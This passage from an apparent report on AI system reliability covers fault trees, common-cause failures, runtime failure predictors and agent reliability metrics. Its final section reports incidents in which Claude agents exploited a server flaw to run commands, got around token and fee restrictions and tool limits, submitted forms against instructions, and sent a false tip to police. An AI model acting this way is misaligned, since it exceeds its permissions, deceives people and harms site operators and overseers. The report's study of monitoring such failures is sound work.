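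The figures are illustrative, and according to the framework, its examples sacrifice some realism. The calculation also leaves out software bugs because engineers have no generally accepted way to estimate how often bugs cause failures. For bugs, BMW relies on the development practices that the safety standards prescribe. The total covers only the scenarios on the engineers' list, and according to the framework, no known method can guarantee that the list is complete.

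### The same error in different places

A single figure for perception quality may not show where errors matter. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) divides driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is driving faster or slower than 15 metres per second, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. The paper uses recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between states. It assumes that accidents above 15 metres per second are serious and that slower ones are minor.

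They then let the car overlook one hazard in 1,000 in one of the four braking states at a time. At high speed, this error caused more serious accidents between intersections than at them. At low speed, it caused more minor accidents at intersections than between them. A likely reason for the high-speed result is that cars seldom have to brake at an intersection while still going fast. In the recordings, a fast car began to brake and stayed in the same speed range and part of the road 2,870 times between intersections, but only twice at an intersection.

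A developer with a limited budget should therefore improve perception for fast driving between intersections first, even if tests show the same error probability everywhere. The ranking might differ for another city, because it depends on the traffic in the recordings.

The car had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours when perception errors were possible in all four braking states. The chance rose to 1.2 per cent in the worst case when Popov and colleagues instead gave the car perfect perception and let its driving policy (the software that decides how to respond) fail. They conclude that the driving policy matters most, which is a problem for the 2022 model because it assumes faultless planning. But the comparison is weak, because the researchers chose both inputs, and one is a probability per hazard while the other is a rate over time.

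Popov and colleagues also acknowledge that once a fleet has driven far enough for a good estimate of its accident rate, counting the accidents would give a more certain answer than feeding the same data into such a model. They recommend the model for early design, when there are no accidents to count and engineers have to decide how reliable each part must be.

### Shared failures

In the fault tree for the emergency brake, the camera and the radar each failed once in 10,000 demands, and together once in 100 million. Now suppose that 1 per cent of each sensor's failures have a cause that also disables the other sensor. These shared failures alone occur once in a million demands:

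| Share of sensor failures in common | Both sensors miss the obstacle | The car does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 3 in 10 million |
| 1% | About 1 in 1 million | 13 in 10 million |
| 10% | About 1 in 100,000 | 103 in 10 million |

A dependence of 1 per cent makes the double failure a hundred times as likely. Shared sensor failures then replace the brakes as the main source of risk, accounting for about three quarters of it, so the advice to the engineers changes.

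When several parts fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. BMW's framework gives several examples. Radar and lidar software can both have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from its background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery, which lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. On a slippery road, a car that loses control of its steering may also be unable to make the emergency stop meant to protect it.

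Designers can reduce the problem by using sensors that work on different physical principles and by training their software on separate data. They can also calculate the failure rate separately for each known cause, such as rain, and then combine the results. Unknown causes are harder to account for. Designers often assume that a fixed share of failures is common, like the 1 per cent above, but they have to justify the number. If the true share is 1 per cent, they can expect only one shared failure in a million encounters. Measuring that share would take about as many tests as measuring the failure rate of the whole car, which they were trying to avoid.

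### Programs written separately

It is often reasonable to assume that hardware fails independently, because engineers can put two computers in separate cases, with separate power supplies, and shield them from each other. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed a similar method for software, called N-version programming. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the teams make different mistakes, the vote corrects them.

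Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested in the 1980s whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. According to Butler and Finelli's summary, the experiment ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average. If two average versions failed independently, both would fail on the same input only about once in two million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99 per cent confidence.

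Programs written separately can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 99 per cent of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and each program fails on 7 per cent of the rest. Each program then has an average failure rate of 0.07 per cent, as in the experiment. But two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.07² of all inputs, or about 1 in 20,000, which is a hundred times the rate for independent failures. Sensors can fail together in fog for the same reason.

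In this example a second program is still worth having, since both fail together only a fourteenth as often as one fails alone, but it would be wrong to claim a factor of more than a thousand. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* also cautions that the large gains from redundant hardware do not automatically carry over to software.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it had done. According to Butler and Finelli, other researchers' experiments confirmed the main result. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that interest in the method has recently revived because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. However, versions from the same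 model may well share its mistakes.

The 27 programs were arguably not very reliable, but according to Butler and Finelli, nobody could find out whether better ones fail independently. They consider three programs that vote, each of which gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently and run once a second, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without assuming independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

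Testing cannot settle which figure is right. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, a shared failure would occur about once in several billion hours. If the true figure is once in 10 million hours, the system is hundreds of times less reliable than independence would imply, but a hundred years of testing would still have a 92 per cent chance of revealing no shared failure. Experiments can therefore disprove independence when shared failures are common, but they can't confirm it at the very low failure rates where people most want to rely on it.

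Decomposition is still useful when the claimed failure rate is not extremely low. A claim of one failure in 100,000 encounters depends much less on the assumption that parts fail independently than a claim of one in a billion does, and a factory or a car company can often check the weaker claim in use. Confirming an extremely low rate directly would take an impossible amount of testing, and verifying the independence assumption behind the calculation would take just as much.

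### Systems without natural parts

Every method described so far requires parts with separate jobs. An end-to-end driving system may have none, because a single neural network turns camera images directly into a path or steering commands. Engineers can list the network's layers, but they can't count a layer's failures because nobody has specified what each layer should produce. They can still apply the seven failure modes to the network's overall function, for example by asking what happens if it brakes late or steers too far. But the network is a single box in a fault tree, so they can only learn its failure probability by testing the whole network.

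Some developers train the network to report the objects it has detected as well as the path it has chosen. This helps with diagnosis, but the network may not base its path on the objects it reports. A more useful approach is to add a separate part that engineers can check. In BMW's design, a "comfort channel" does the ordinary driving, and a simple monitor for each of the three sensors checks the distance to any obstacle. For a stationary obstacle, the safe distance is

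*d* = *v*² / (2*a*) + *vT* + *m*

where *v* is the car's speed, *a* its deceleration under hard braking, *T* the reaction delay and *m* a margin for control errors. At 60 kilometres per hour, with a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a delay of half a second and a margin of 1 metre, the safe distance is 29 metres. If at least two monitors find that the car is closer than this and the comfort channel has not responded sufficiently, the car makes an emergency stop.

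An end-to-end network could replace the comfort channel. The fault tree would then have an "and" again, since the car would hit an obstacle only if the network drove dangerously and the monitors missed it. If the network drives dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitors miss one such case in 10,000, the car fails once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test both figures separately, and the distance rule is short enough for them to verify the program that applies it.

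The result again assumes that the network and the monitors fail independently, which is doubtful if they use the same sensors. In BMW's design, neural networks also supply the distances that the monitors use. A proof that a monitor applies its rule correctly doesn't show that the distance it receives is correct, and a monitor that receives no sign of an obstacle will not brake for it. Giving the monitors their own sensors would help, but it would require more hardware and probably cause more false alarms.

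A monitor also protects only against the dangers its rules cover. The Waymo cars that illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin could have kept a safe distance from every vehicle while doing so. To prevent this, a monitor would need to recognise a school bus and its flashing lights, probably with another neural network.

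## Can a system be warned before it fails?

BMW's distance monitors react to one kind of danger, which engineers described in advance. A runtime failure predictor is a monitor meant to warn of failures more generally, including ones for which nobody wrote a rule. It runs alongside the system, computes a score several times a second and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Something must then respond, for example by slowing the car, stopping it or asking a person to take over. The alarm helps only if the lead time, the interval between the warning and the failure, is long enough for that response.

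A black-box predictor computes its score only from the system's inputs and outputs. A white-box predictor also uses the system's internals, such as the activity inside a neural network. Agents built on language models can also state how confident they are, which raises separate problems. Much of the earlier research on both kinds of predictor used small neural networks that steer a simulated car.

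### Reconstructing the camera image

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a black-box predictor called SelfOracle. It relies on the idea that a network is most likely to fail on images unlike those it learned from. To measure the difference, it uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. An autoencoder that has seen only sunny roads rebuilds sunny roads well and snowy ones badly. The method has five steps:

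1. Drive the car by hand in normal conditions and train the autoencoder on the recorded images.
2. Rebuild each of these images and compute the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the rebuilt pixels and the original ones.
3. Fit a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, to the errors.
4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, and set the threshold so that only this share of normal errors lies above it.
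5. While the car drives itself, average the errors of the last few images and raise an alarm if the average passes the threshold.

The averaging prevents a single odd image from causing an alarm. In one example from the paper, the fitted curve has a mean error of 0.038. For a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is 0.065, or 1.7 times the mean error.

The researchers tested three steering networks on three tracks, in sunshine and in seven combinations of darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as correct only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The best autoencoder gave these results, where the false-alarm figures are shares of the windows that did not precede a failure:

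| False-alarm rate chosen | Failures predicted | False alarms in normal conditions | False alarms in altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction gives the 77 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but in the results the false-alarm rate at that threshold was 4.6 per cent.

SelfOracle's predictions were hardly worse when the researchers required them up to six seconds before a failure. The researchers suggest this was because the test tracks had unusual light or weather almost throughout. SelfOracle may have been detecting bad weather more than an approaching failure. In the altered conditions, 1,027 of its 1,432 alarms at the looser threshold were false, because unfamiliar input often does no harm.

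### Measuring a network's uncertainty

An autoencoder examines the images but not the network that steers. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with white-box methods, which do examine the network. The most successful was a deep ensemble. To build one, engineers train several copies of the steering network on the same images, starting each copy from different random values. The uncertainty score is the variance of the copies' steering angles. If five copies steer by 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 degrees, the variance is 0.004. If they steer by −4, 3, 0, 6 and −1 degrees, it is about 12, and the car is probably in a situation that the training did not cover.

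The test used recordings of simulated drives with 265 failures. Some happened in bad weather, and others happened in sunshine because researchers had deliberately impaired the steering network. The table gives the share of failures that each method predicted and the share of its alarms that were correct, averaged over the different conditions:

| Time before the failure | SelfOracle: failures predicted | SelfOracle: alarms correct | Ensemble of 50: failures predicted | Ensemble of 50: alarms correct |
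|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 94% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 seconds | 79% | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 seconds | 64% | 53% | 84% | 89% |

The gap was widest for the impaired networks. SelfOracle predicted 57 per cent of their failures on average, while ensembles of 5 to 50 copies predicted 92 to 95 per cent. SelfOracle measures how unfamiliar an image is, and the camera images showed ordinary sunny roads, so it had little to detect. The 5-copy ensemble was also faster, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image compared with SelfOracle's 12.8.

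These results probably overstate the methods' performance somewhat. Grewal and colleagues report each method at the threshold that gave it the best score in the test, whereas a car company would have to set the threshold in advance. They also seem to have applied their own newly trained ensembles to older recordings of other networks driving. If so, the scores for the impaired networks show how much several unimpaired networks disagreed about the scene, rather than how uncertain the impaired network was.

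An ensemble can also give a wrong answer with high confidence. All the copies learn from the same images, so a situation missing from those images can lead every copy to the same wrong angle, much as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

### Black-box predictors that do more

A car company that buys its steering network from a supplier may have no access to the network's internals or training data. It can still test the network for signs of trouble while the car is driving. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, do this by altering the camera image in a way that should have a known effect and then running the network again. If the image is mirrored, for example, the steering angle should change sign, so the score is

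*u* = |*s* + *s*′|

where *s* is the angle for the original image and *s*′ the angle for the mirrored one. A network that steers 5 degrees left should steer 5 degrees right in the mirror. If it steers only 2 degrees right, the score is 3. Other versions of the check darken or blur the image slightly, which should leave the angle almost unchanged.

On a small physical car, MarMot detected up to 65 per cent of external problems, such as fog, and all of the problems caused by a badly trained network. In simulation, it detected 54 and 88 per cent respectively. A black-box predictor can therefore detect an internal fault on familiar images. However, MarMot misses the fault if the network makes the same mistake on the original image and the altered one.

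Another black-box approach is to forecast the safety margin. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) studied an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to taxi along a runway. It must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. A forecasting program uses the network's recent outputs, the aircraft's recent distance from the line and conditions such as cloud cover to predict the distance over the next three seconds. It gives a range of possible distances with their probabilities, so engineers can choose how pessimistic the warning should be.

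This choice made a large difference for a second rule, which limited how far the aircraft's nose could point away from the right direction. The program predicted 62 per cent of violations when it based its warnings on the middle forecast, and 80 per cent of those warnings were correct. When it instead used a value that the aircraft had a 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding, it predicted 93 per cent of violations, but only 31 per cent of its warnings were correct.

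A forecast of the margin is closer to what engineers want than a measure of unfamiliarity, because harmless snow may be unfamiliar but doesn't change the margin. But the program learned from simulated runs with many violations, so it depends on a simulator that produces realistic failures, whereas SelfOracle needs only data from normal driving.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested a white-box predictor called FIPER on robots that had learned five tasks by imitating people. Simulated robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object into position, while real robots folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair. The researchers provoked failures by changing conditions such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the chair. A run failed if the robot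 did not complete the task in the time allowed.

FIPER combines two scores. One measures how unfamiliar the scene is, using the robot's internal encoding of its camera images. A network with fixed random weights converts each encoding into a list of numbers, and a second network learns from successful runs to reproduce these numbers. When the scene is unfamiliar, the second network's output differs from the first's.

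The other score measures the robot's uncertainty about what to do. FIPER has the robot's network generate many plans for the same moment and computes their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. Variance would be misleading because a robot may be able to pass an obstacle on either side. Its plans would then form two tight groups and have high variance, even though either route is sensible. Entropy is high only when the plans spread out without forming clear groups.

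FIPER adds up each score over a recent stretch of time. Römer and colleagues compared several rules for raising the alarm:

| Rule for an alarm | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Average time of the alarm, as a share of the time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores pass a threshold set separately for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores pass a single threshold that stays the same for the whole run | 59% | 13% | 45% |
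| Either score passes a threshold set separately for each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The rule in the first row had the best balance of accuracy and speed. Its accuracy, averaged over failed and successful runs, ranged from 66 per cent for sorting blocks to 96 per cent for pushing the chair, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The alarm times are measured from the start of the run, so they don't show how long before a failure the alarm came. A robot might have dropped a block before the alarm.

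In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, a much larger network with 7 billion parameters that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On five simulated tasks, it succeeded in 57 of 100 runs with normal images and in 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of each image. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activity in one layer of the network to recognise the last steps before a failure.

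Within failed runs, a step from this final stretch scored higher than a step outside it 97 per cent of the time, whereas comparing the robot's actions on slightly altered images, much as MarMot does, was no better than chance. But when the researchers set the alarm threshold using runs with normal images, the alarm went off an average of 3.3 times per run. Some of these alarms may have been justified, since OpenVLA often failed even with normal images.

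The 97 per cent is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the test runs started from the same positions as the training runs. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the figure fell to 69 per cent. Mahato and Ren therefore present their result as a way to distinguish steps afterwards, not as a demonstration that the classifier predicts failures in new runs.

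### Conformal calibration

SelfOracle's threshold is correct only if a gamma curve fits the errors. Conformal calibration, which Römer and colleagues use, does not assume any particular curve. Suppose engineers record *n* successful runs and note the highest score in each. If a new successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 runs. If the engineers set the threshold at the *k*th lowest of their *n* recorded scores, then

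P(false alarm during the new run) ≤ 1 − *k* / (*n* + 1)

With 50 runs and the threshold at the 46th score, the bound is 5/51, or 9.8 per cent. The lowest possible bound depends on the number of runs. It is 1/11, or 9 per cent, with 10 runs, and reaching 1 per cent requires at least 99. Römer and colleagues had 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

The bound applies only to false alarms, not to missed failures. It also requires the new run to take place under the same conditions as the recorded ones, which rules out a worn gripper, a new size of block, a software update or the first snow of the winter. People most want a predictor in these situations, but it may then raise alarms constantly while the system works well.

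FIPER flagged 35 per cent of successful runs under its best rule. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the tests deliberately included successful runs in changed conditions, and the proof doesn't cover the best rule's use of a separate threshold for each moment. If a run had 100 moments, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 63 per cent of successful runs would have at least one. Real scores change gradually, so the figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 1 per cent.

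### Checking a runway against its known shape

Engineers can sometimes calibrate an alarm using geometry instead of past runs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) does this for an aircraft that locates itself from camera images of the runway. A neural network marks the four corners of the runway and gives an uncertainty for each. A program then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these corners, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and compares the two sets of points.

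Four corners provide eight coordinates, and position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two pieces of information for the check. The program divides each mismatch by the network's uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up. If the uncertainties are right, the chance that this sum exceeds *x* is e^(−*x*/2), so a threshold of 9.2 gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

The researchers tested the check by moving the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true place. The resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones, but the researchers do not report a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a lead time. An error of 184 metres is large, and smaller ones would be harder to detect. The check also cannot detect errors that are consistent with one another. For example, if the network marked the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the program would find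 a position that matched them perfectly.

The check detects an existing error and doesn't predict a future one. It can still warn of a failure of the aircraft if the crew or the autopilot can respond before the wrong position affects the landing.

### Rare failures and false alarms

All the tests above contained many failures, whereas a system in service fails rarely. This changes what an alarm means. Suppose one minute in 10,000 precedes a failure, and a monitor raises an alarm in 90 per cent of those minutes and in 1 per cent of all others. In a million minutes:

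- 100 minutes precede a failure, and the monitor raises an alarm in 90 of them.
- 999,900 minutes do not, and the monitor raises an alarm in 9,999 of them.

There are about 111 false alarms for each correct one, so fewer than 1 per cent of alarms are correct. The same monitor looks very different in a test with more failures:

| Minutes that precede a failure | False alarms for each correct one |
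|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 111 |

At the lowest failure rate, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009 per cent to give only one false alarm for each correct one. SelfOracle's looser threshold gave false alarms in 4.6 per cent of three-second windows in normal conditions, or about one a minute. The stricter threshold would still give two or three an hour, and it missed 44 per cent of failures.

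A high share of correct alarms in a test may show only that the test contained many failures. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) tested scores for checking a robot's planned movements before the robot carries them out, using a test set in which 88 per cent of the sequences had been altered. One score ranked an altered sequence above a normal one only 59 per cent of the time, but its average precision (roughly, the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all thresholds) was 0.90. A monitor that always raised an alarm would have been right 88 per cent of the time. For OpenVLA, where few steps come just before a failure, the classifier that ranked steps correctly 97 per cent of the time had an average precision of only 0.35.

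Whether 111 false alarms are too many depends on the response. If every response worked, acting on all the alarms would be worthwhile when a failure did more than about 112 times as much harm as one response. Slowing down slightly for a few seconds easily passes this test if it prevents a serious crash. Stopping in a motorway lane probably does not, because the stop may itself cause a crash.

Requests for human help can take up a lot of staff time across a fleet, even if each one seems to take little. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per minute, 1,000 cars would send ten needless requests a minute. Heavy rain could raise the rate for every car in a city at once, and the staff might then fall behind, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout.

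Combining two scores can reduce false alarms, but by less than multiplying their false-alarm rates would suggest, because the same strange image may look unfamiliar and also make the robot's next action uncertain. In FIPER's results, requiring both scores to indicate failure reduced the share of successful runs flagged from 95 to 35 per cent, but missed 9 per cent of failures.

### Warnings that come too late

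Sharifi and colleagues chose a forecast of three seconds because they considered this the minimum time a person needs to take control at 30 miles per hour. The car travels 40 metres in that time, and the person still has to steer or brake afterwards. An automatic response is faster. With a half-second delay and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car takes 2.4 seconds to stop from 30 miles per hour and 4.3 seconds from 60. Under these assumptions, three seconds is enough warning for an automatic stop at city speeds but not on a fast road.

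The ensemble of 50 networks predicted every failure one second ahead, but that was too late for either a person or the brakes to stop the car. Three seconds ahead, it missed 16 per cent of failures overall and 30 per cent of those in moderately bad weather.

Waiting for more evidence makes an alarm more reliable but later. Römer and colleagues found that adding up scores from the start of a run, instead of over a recent stretch, could improve accuracy but delayed the alarm considerably. Much of the improvement occurred because failed runs lasted longer than successful ones, so their scores had more time to build up.

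The recorded time of a failure can also make a warning seem more useful than it was. Mahato and Ren recorded each failure at the moment the robot picked up the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress, or at the end of the time allowed if a program detected none of these events. They warn that a robot may have lost any chance of recovering well before the recorded time, in which case an alarm 15 steps before that time would not have helped.

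Some failures may give a predictor almost nothing to detect in advance. In the Santa Monica collision, the girl came out from between queued vehicles, and Waymo says its car detected her at once. A monitor of the car's uncertainty might have detected nothing unusual before she appeared. To warn earlier, it would have had to treat the school drop-off itself as a risk, as Koopman thinks a careful driver would.

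An early warning can also lead to the wrong response. The Waymo car in Austin was standing still, with plenty of time, when it sent a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The query was in effect a warning, but the answer was wrong, so the car drove past the bus.

### Scoring a prevented failure

When a system stops because of a warning, no one can observe whether it would have failed otherwise. Suppose a fleet of cars stops after each of 100 alarms and has no crashes. A perfect predictor could produce this record, but so could one that raises alarms at random in cars that were never in danger. Engineers who counted every uneventful stop as a false alarm would raise the alarm threshold, and would discover their mistake only when cars began to crash.

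Most of the studies above avoid the problem by computing the alarms without acting on them. Mahato and Ren also tried responses such as aborting the run, but kept those results separate because aborting changes the run they were scoring. Tests that don't act on alarms show whether alarms precede failures, but not whether a response would have prevented the failures.

A simulator can show whether a warning was correct and whether it was useful. Engineers save the state of the simulation when the car's alarm goes off, then continue from that point twice, once with the response to the alarm and once without. If the car crashes only without the response, the warning was correct and useful. If it crashes both times, the warning came too late or the response was wrong. If it crashes only with the response, the alarm did harm.

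Outside a simulator, engineers can ignore a random half of the alarms and compare the outcomes. If 5 of 50 ignored alarms lead to failures, about one alarm in ten was correct, and the number of failures after the other 50 shows how well the response works. This is reasonable for a robot that stacks blocks, but ignoring an alarm in a car with passengers could kill someone. For driverless cars, engineers therefore depend mainly on simulations and on test drives with a person ready to take over. If the test driver takes over early, engineers again can't be sure what the car would have done.

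## Do these methods work for AI agents built on language models?

In a software agent built on a language model, the model chooses an action, such as searching the web, running code or filling in a form, reads the result and then chooses the next action. Engineers can test such an agent far more often than a car, because a test uses only computing time and puts no pedestrians at risk. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs its evaluation tasks hundreds to thousands of times, partly to catch rare abnormal behaviour. Even so, the company took more than two months to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police.

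### Judging the whole run

The tip is one of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

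Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the server case in more detail. Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool, which returned an error. The model found a script on the server that would send it any file it requested, and used it to copy the script's own code. It found a flaw in that code that let it run commands on the server, which it did to complete the calculations. A grader who checked only the final numbers could have recorded a success.

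The set *F* of failing runs has to include runs in which the agent exceeds its permissions, even if it finishes the task. The trajectory to be judged is the full log of commands, requests and messages. Pan and colleagues likewise define failure to include both wrong outcomes and unacceptable processes, such as unauthorised actions and privacy breaches.

It is harder to write down what the agent may do. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly breached an instruction to stop before the final submission of a form, submitting several times because it expected another confirmation page. It is less clear whether the same model committed a breach when it wrote a false tip while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it wrote that it remembered seeing someone matching the description. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal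 information but not submitting forms, so the run complied with the written rules, as did the lane keeper that hit a lorry because its specification forbade crossing a line.

People can also disagree about what counts as a permission. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, then used them to query the map's server directly. Anthropic describes this as working around a restriction, while Engadget's headline about this and other incidents was *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

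The police department's filter marked the tip as spam, and the sender had left the name and contact fields blank. The failure was visible at the agent's boundary, but nothing in the tip identified an AI system as the sender. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the submission, while reviewing the logs. An evaluator who doesn't read the logs will miss failures like this, and evaluators with thousands of long logs usually have another language model read them.

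### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues, who also reanalysed the disengagements of California's test cars, sort the failures of AI systems into four levels. Applied to the university server, the levels look like this:

| Level | What goes wrong | In the university case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data, a tool or the infrastructure gives a wrong result or none | The analysis tool returns an error |
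| 2. Operational loop | The agent skips a check, retries without limit, or stops or asks for help too late | The agent looks for another way in when it should report the error |
| 3. Agentic conduct | The agent's actions violate limits on authorisation, honesty, privacy or safety | The agent runs commands on a server it has no authority to control |
| 4. Network and governance | Several agents, or the people and rules around them, let a failure arise or spread | The evaluation gives the agent live internet access, and nothing blocks the commands |

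One incident can belong to all four levels, so adding up the totals for each level would count some incidents more than once. The scheme is more useful for choosing a remedy. A more reliable analysis tool would have prevented this chain of events, but the next error message might have started another. A check outside the model that blocks such commands would work regardless of what had gone wrong earlier. Pan and colleagues advise engineers to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, and to restrict its authority as they would for an untrusted account. The agent must not be able to waive those restrictions.

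The levels also allow for system accidents. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, yet no single part appears to have failed when examined alone.

More debatably, Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a reasoning failure if the reasoning the model wrote before it was invalid. In the 2004 vocabulary, the invalid reasoning would be an error that never reached the boundary, unless the reasoning is part of the service, as when a doctor reads the explanation before deciding on a treatment. They also count it as a success when an agent notices that its reasoning is unsupported and hands the question to a person. As with a car that stops safely, a user who needed the answer may disagree.

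### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Most benchmarks for agents report accuracy, the share of tasks completed, often from one attempt at each task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, add measures of four other properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Property | Main formula | Meaning of the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of outcomes | Average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks | *p* is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed |
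| Robustness | *A*′ / *A*, or 1 if that is lower | *A* is accuracy in normal conditions, *A*′ in altered ones |
| Predictability | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)² | *c* is the agent's stated confidence; *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | 1 − *v* × *h* | *v* is the share of tasks with a violation, *h* the average severity of those violations |

Suppose two agents each complete 60 per cent of tasks. One always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds in three runs out of five on every task, so its consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but it would have to check every result from the second.

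The researchers tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks after discarding 24 that contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with 20 per cent probability. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence and a language model checked the logs for violations.

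Over 24 months of releases, reliability rose far less than accuracy. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some attempts and failed it on others. Most handled broken tools well, but many were sensitive to rewordings that kept the request's meaning.

The rise is small partly because of how the researchers built the score. Most models already scored near the maximum when tools failed or formats changed, so those scores had little room to improve. The consistency score is also higher when an agent takes the same actions in the same order, although a user may not care which route it takes to a correct answer. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways. The scoring method is a less likely explanation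 for the low consistency of outcomes. With only five runs, the formula even overstates this consistency slightly, since an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, when its true value is 0.

The predictability results matter for warnings during operation. An agent that always states 80 per cent confidence and succeeds 80 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which results to check. Calibration has clearly improved in recent models. Their ability to tell successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A company that asked for human review whenever an agent reported low confidence would therefore be better protected on some tasks than on others.

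Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters, but their safety formula is also an average. An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits a violation of the highest severity in 1 per cent of its tasks or one of the lowest severity (weighted 0.25) in 4 per cent. On τ-bench, the newest models had markedly fewer violations than older ones, and the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund.

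### Would enough capability make these measures redundant?

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways unless that accuracy is perfect, so measures other than accuracy are useful. One objection is that separate measures might distract from the simpler goal of making agents more capable, because an agent that completes every task is also perfectly consistent and can correctly state full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are well short of it on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

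The objection already matters when accuracy is high but not perfect, though. If overall accuracy is *A*, the consistency score cannot be lower than (2*A* − 1)². At 60 per cent accuracy the minimum is 0.04, so consistency could take almost any value. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95 per cent accuracy and 0.96 at 99 per cent, so a separate measure of outcome consistency adds little for very accurate agents.

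But accuracy does not limit violations in this way. The Claude model that ran commands on the university's server finished its calculations, and a more capable model may well find more ways like this to finish a task. An agent could complete every task on a benchmark and exceed its permissions on a tenth of them. The argument from capability therefore holds for consistency and calibration but fails for safety, unless the benchmark counts a violation as a failed task.

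### Forecasting rare outputs

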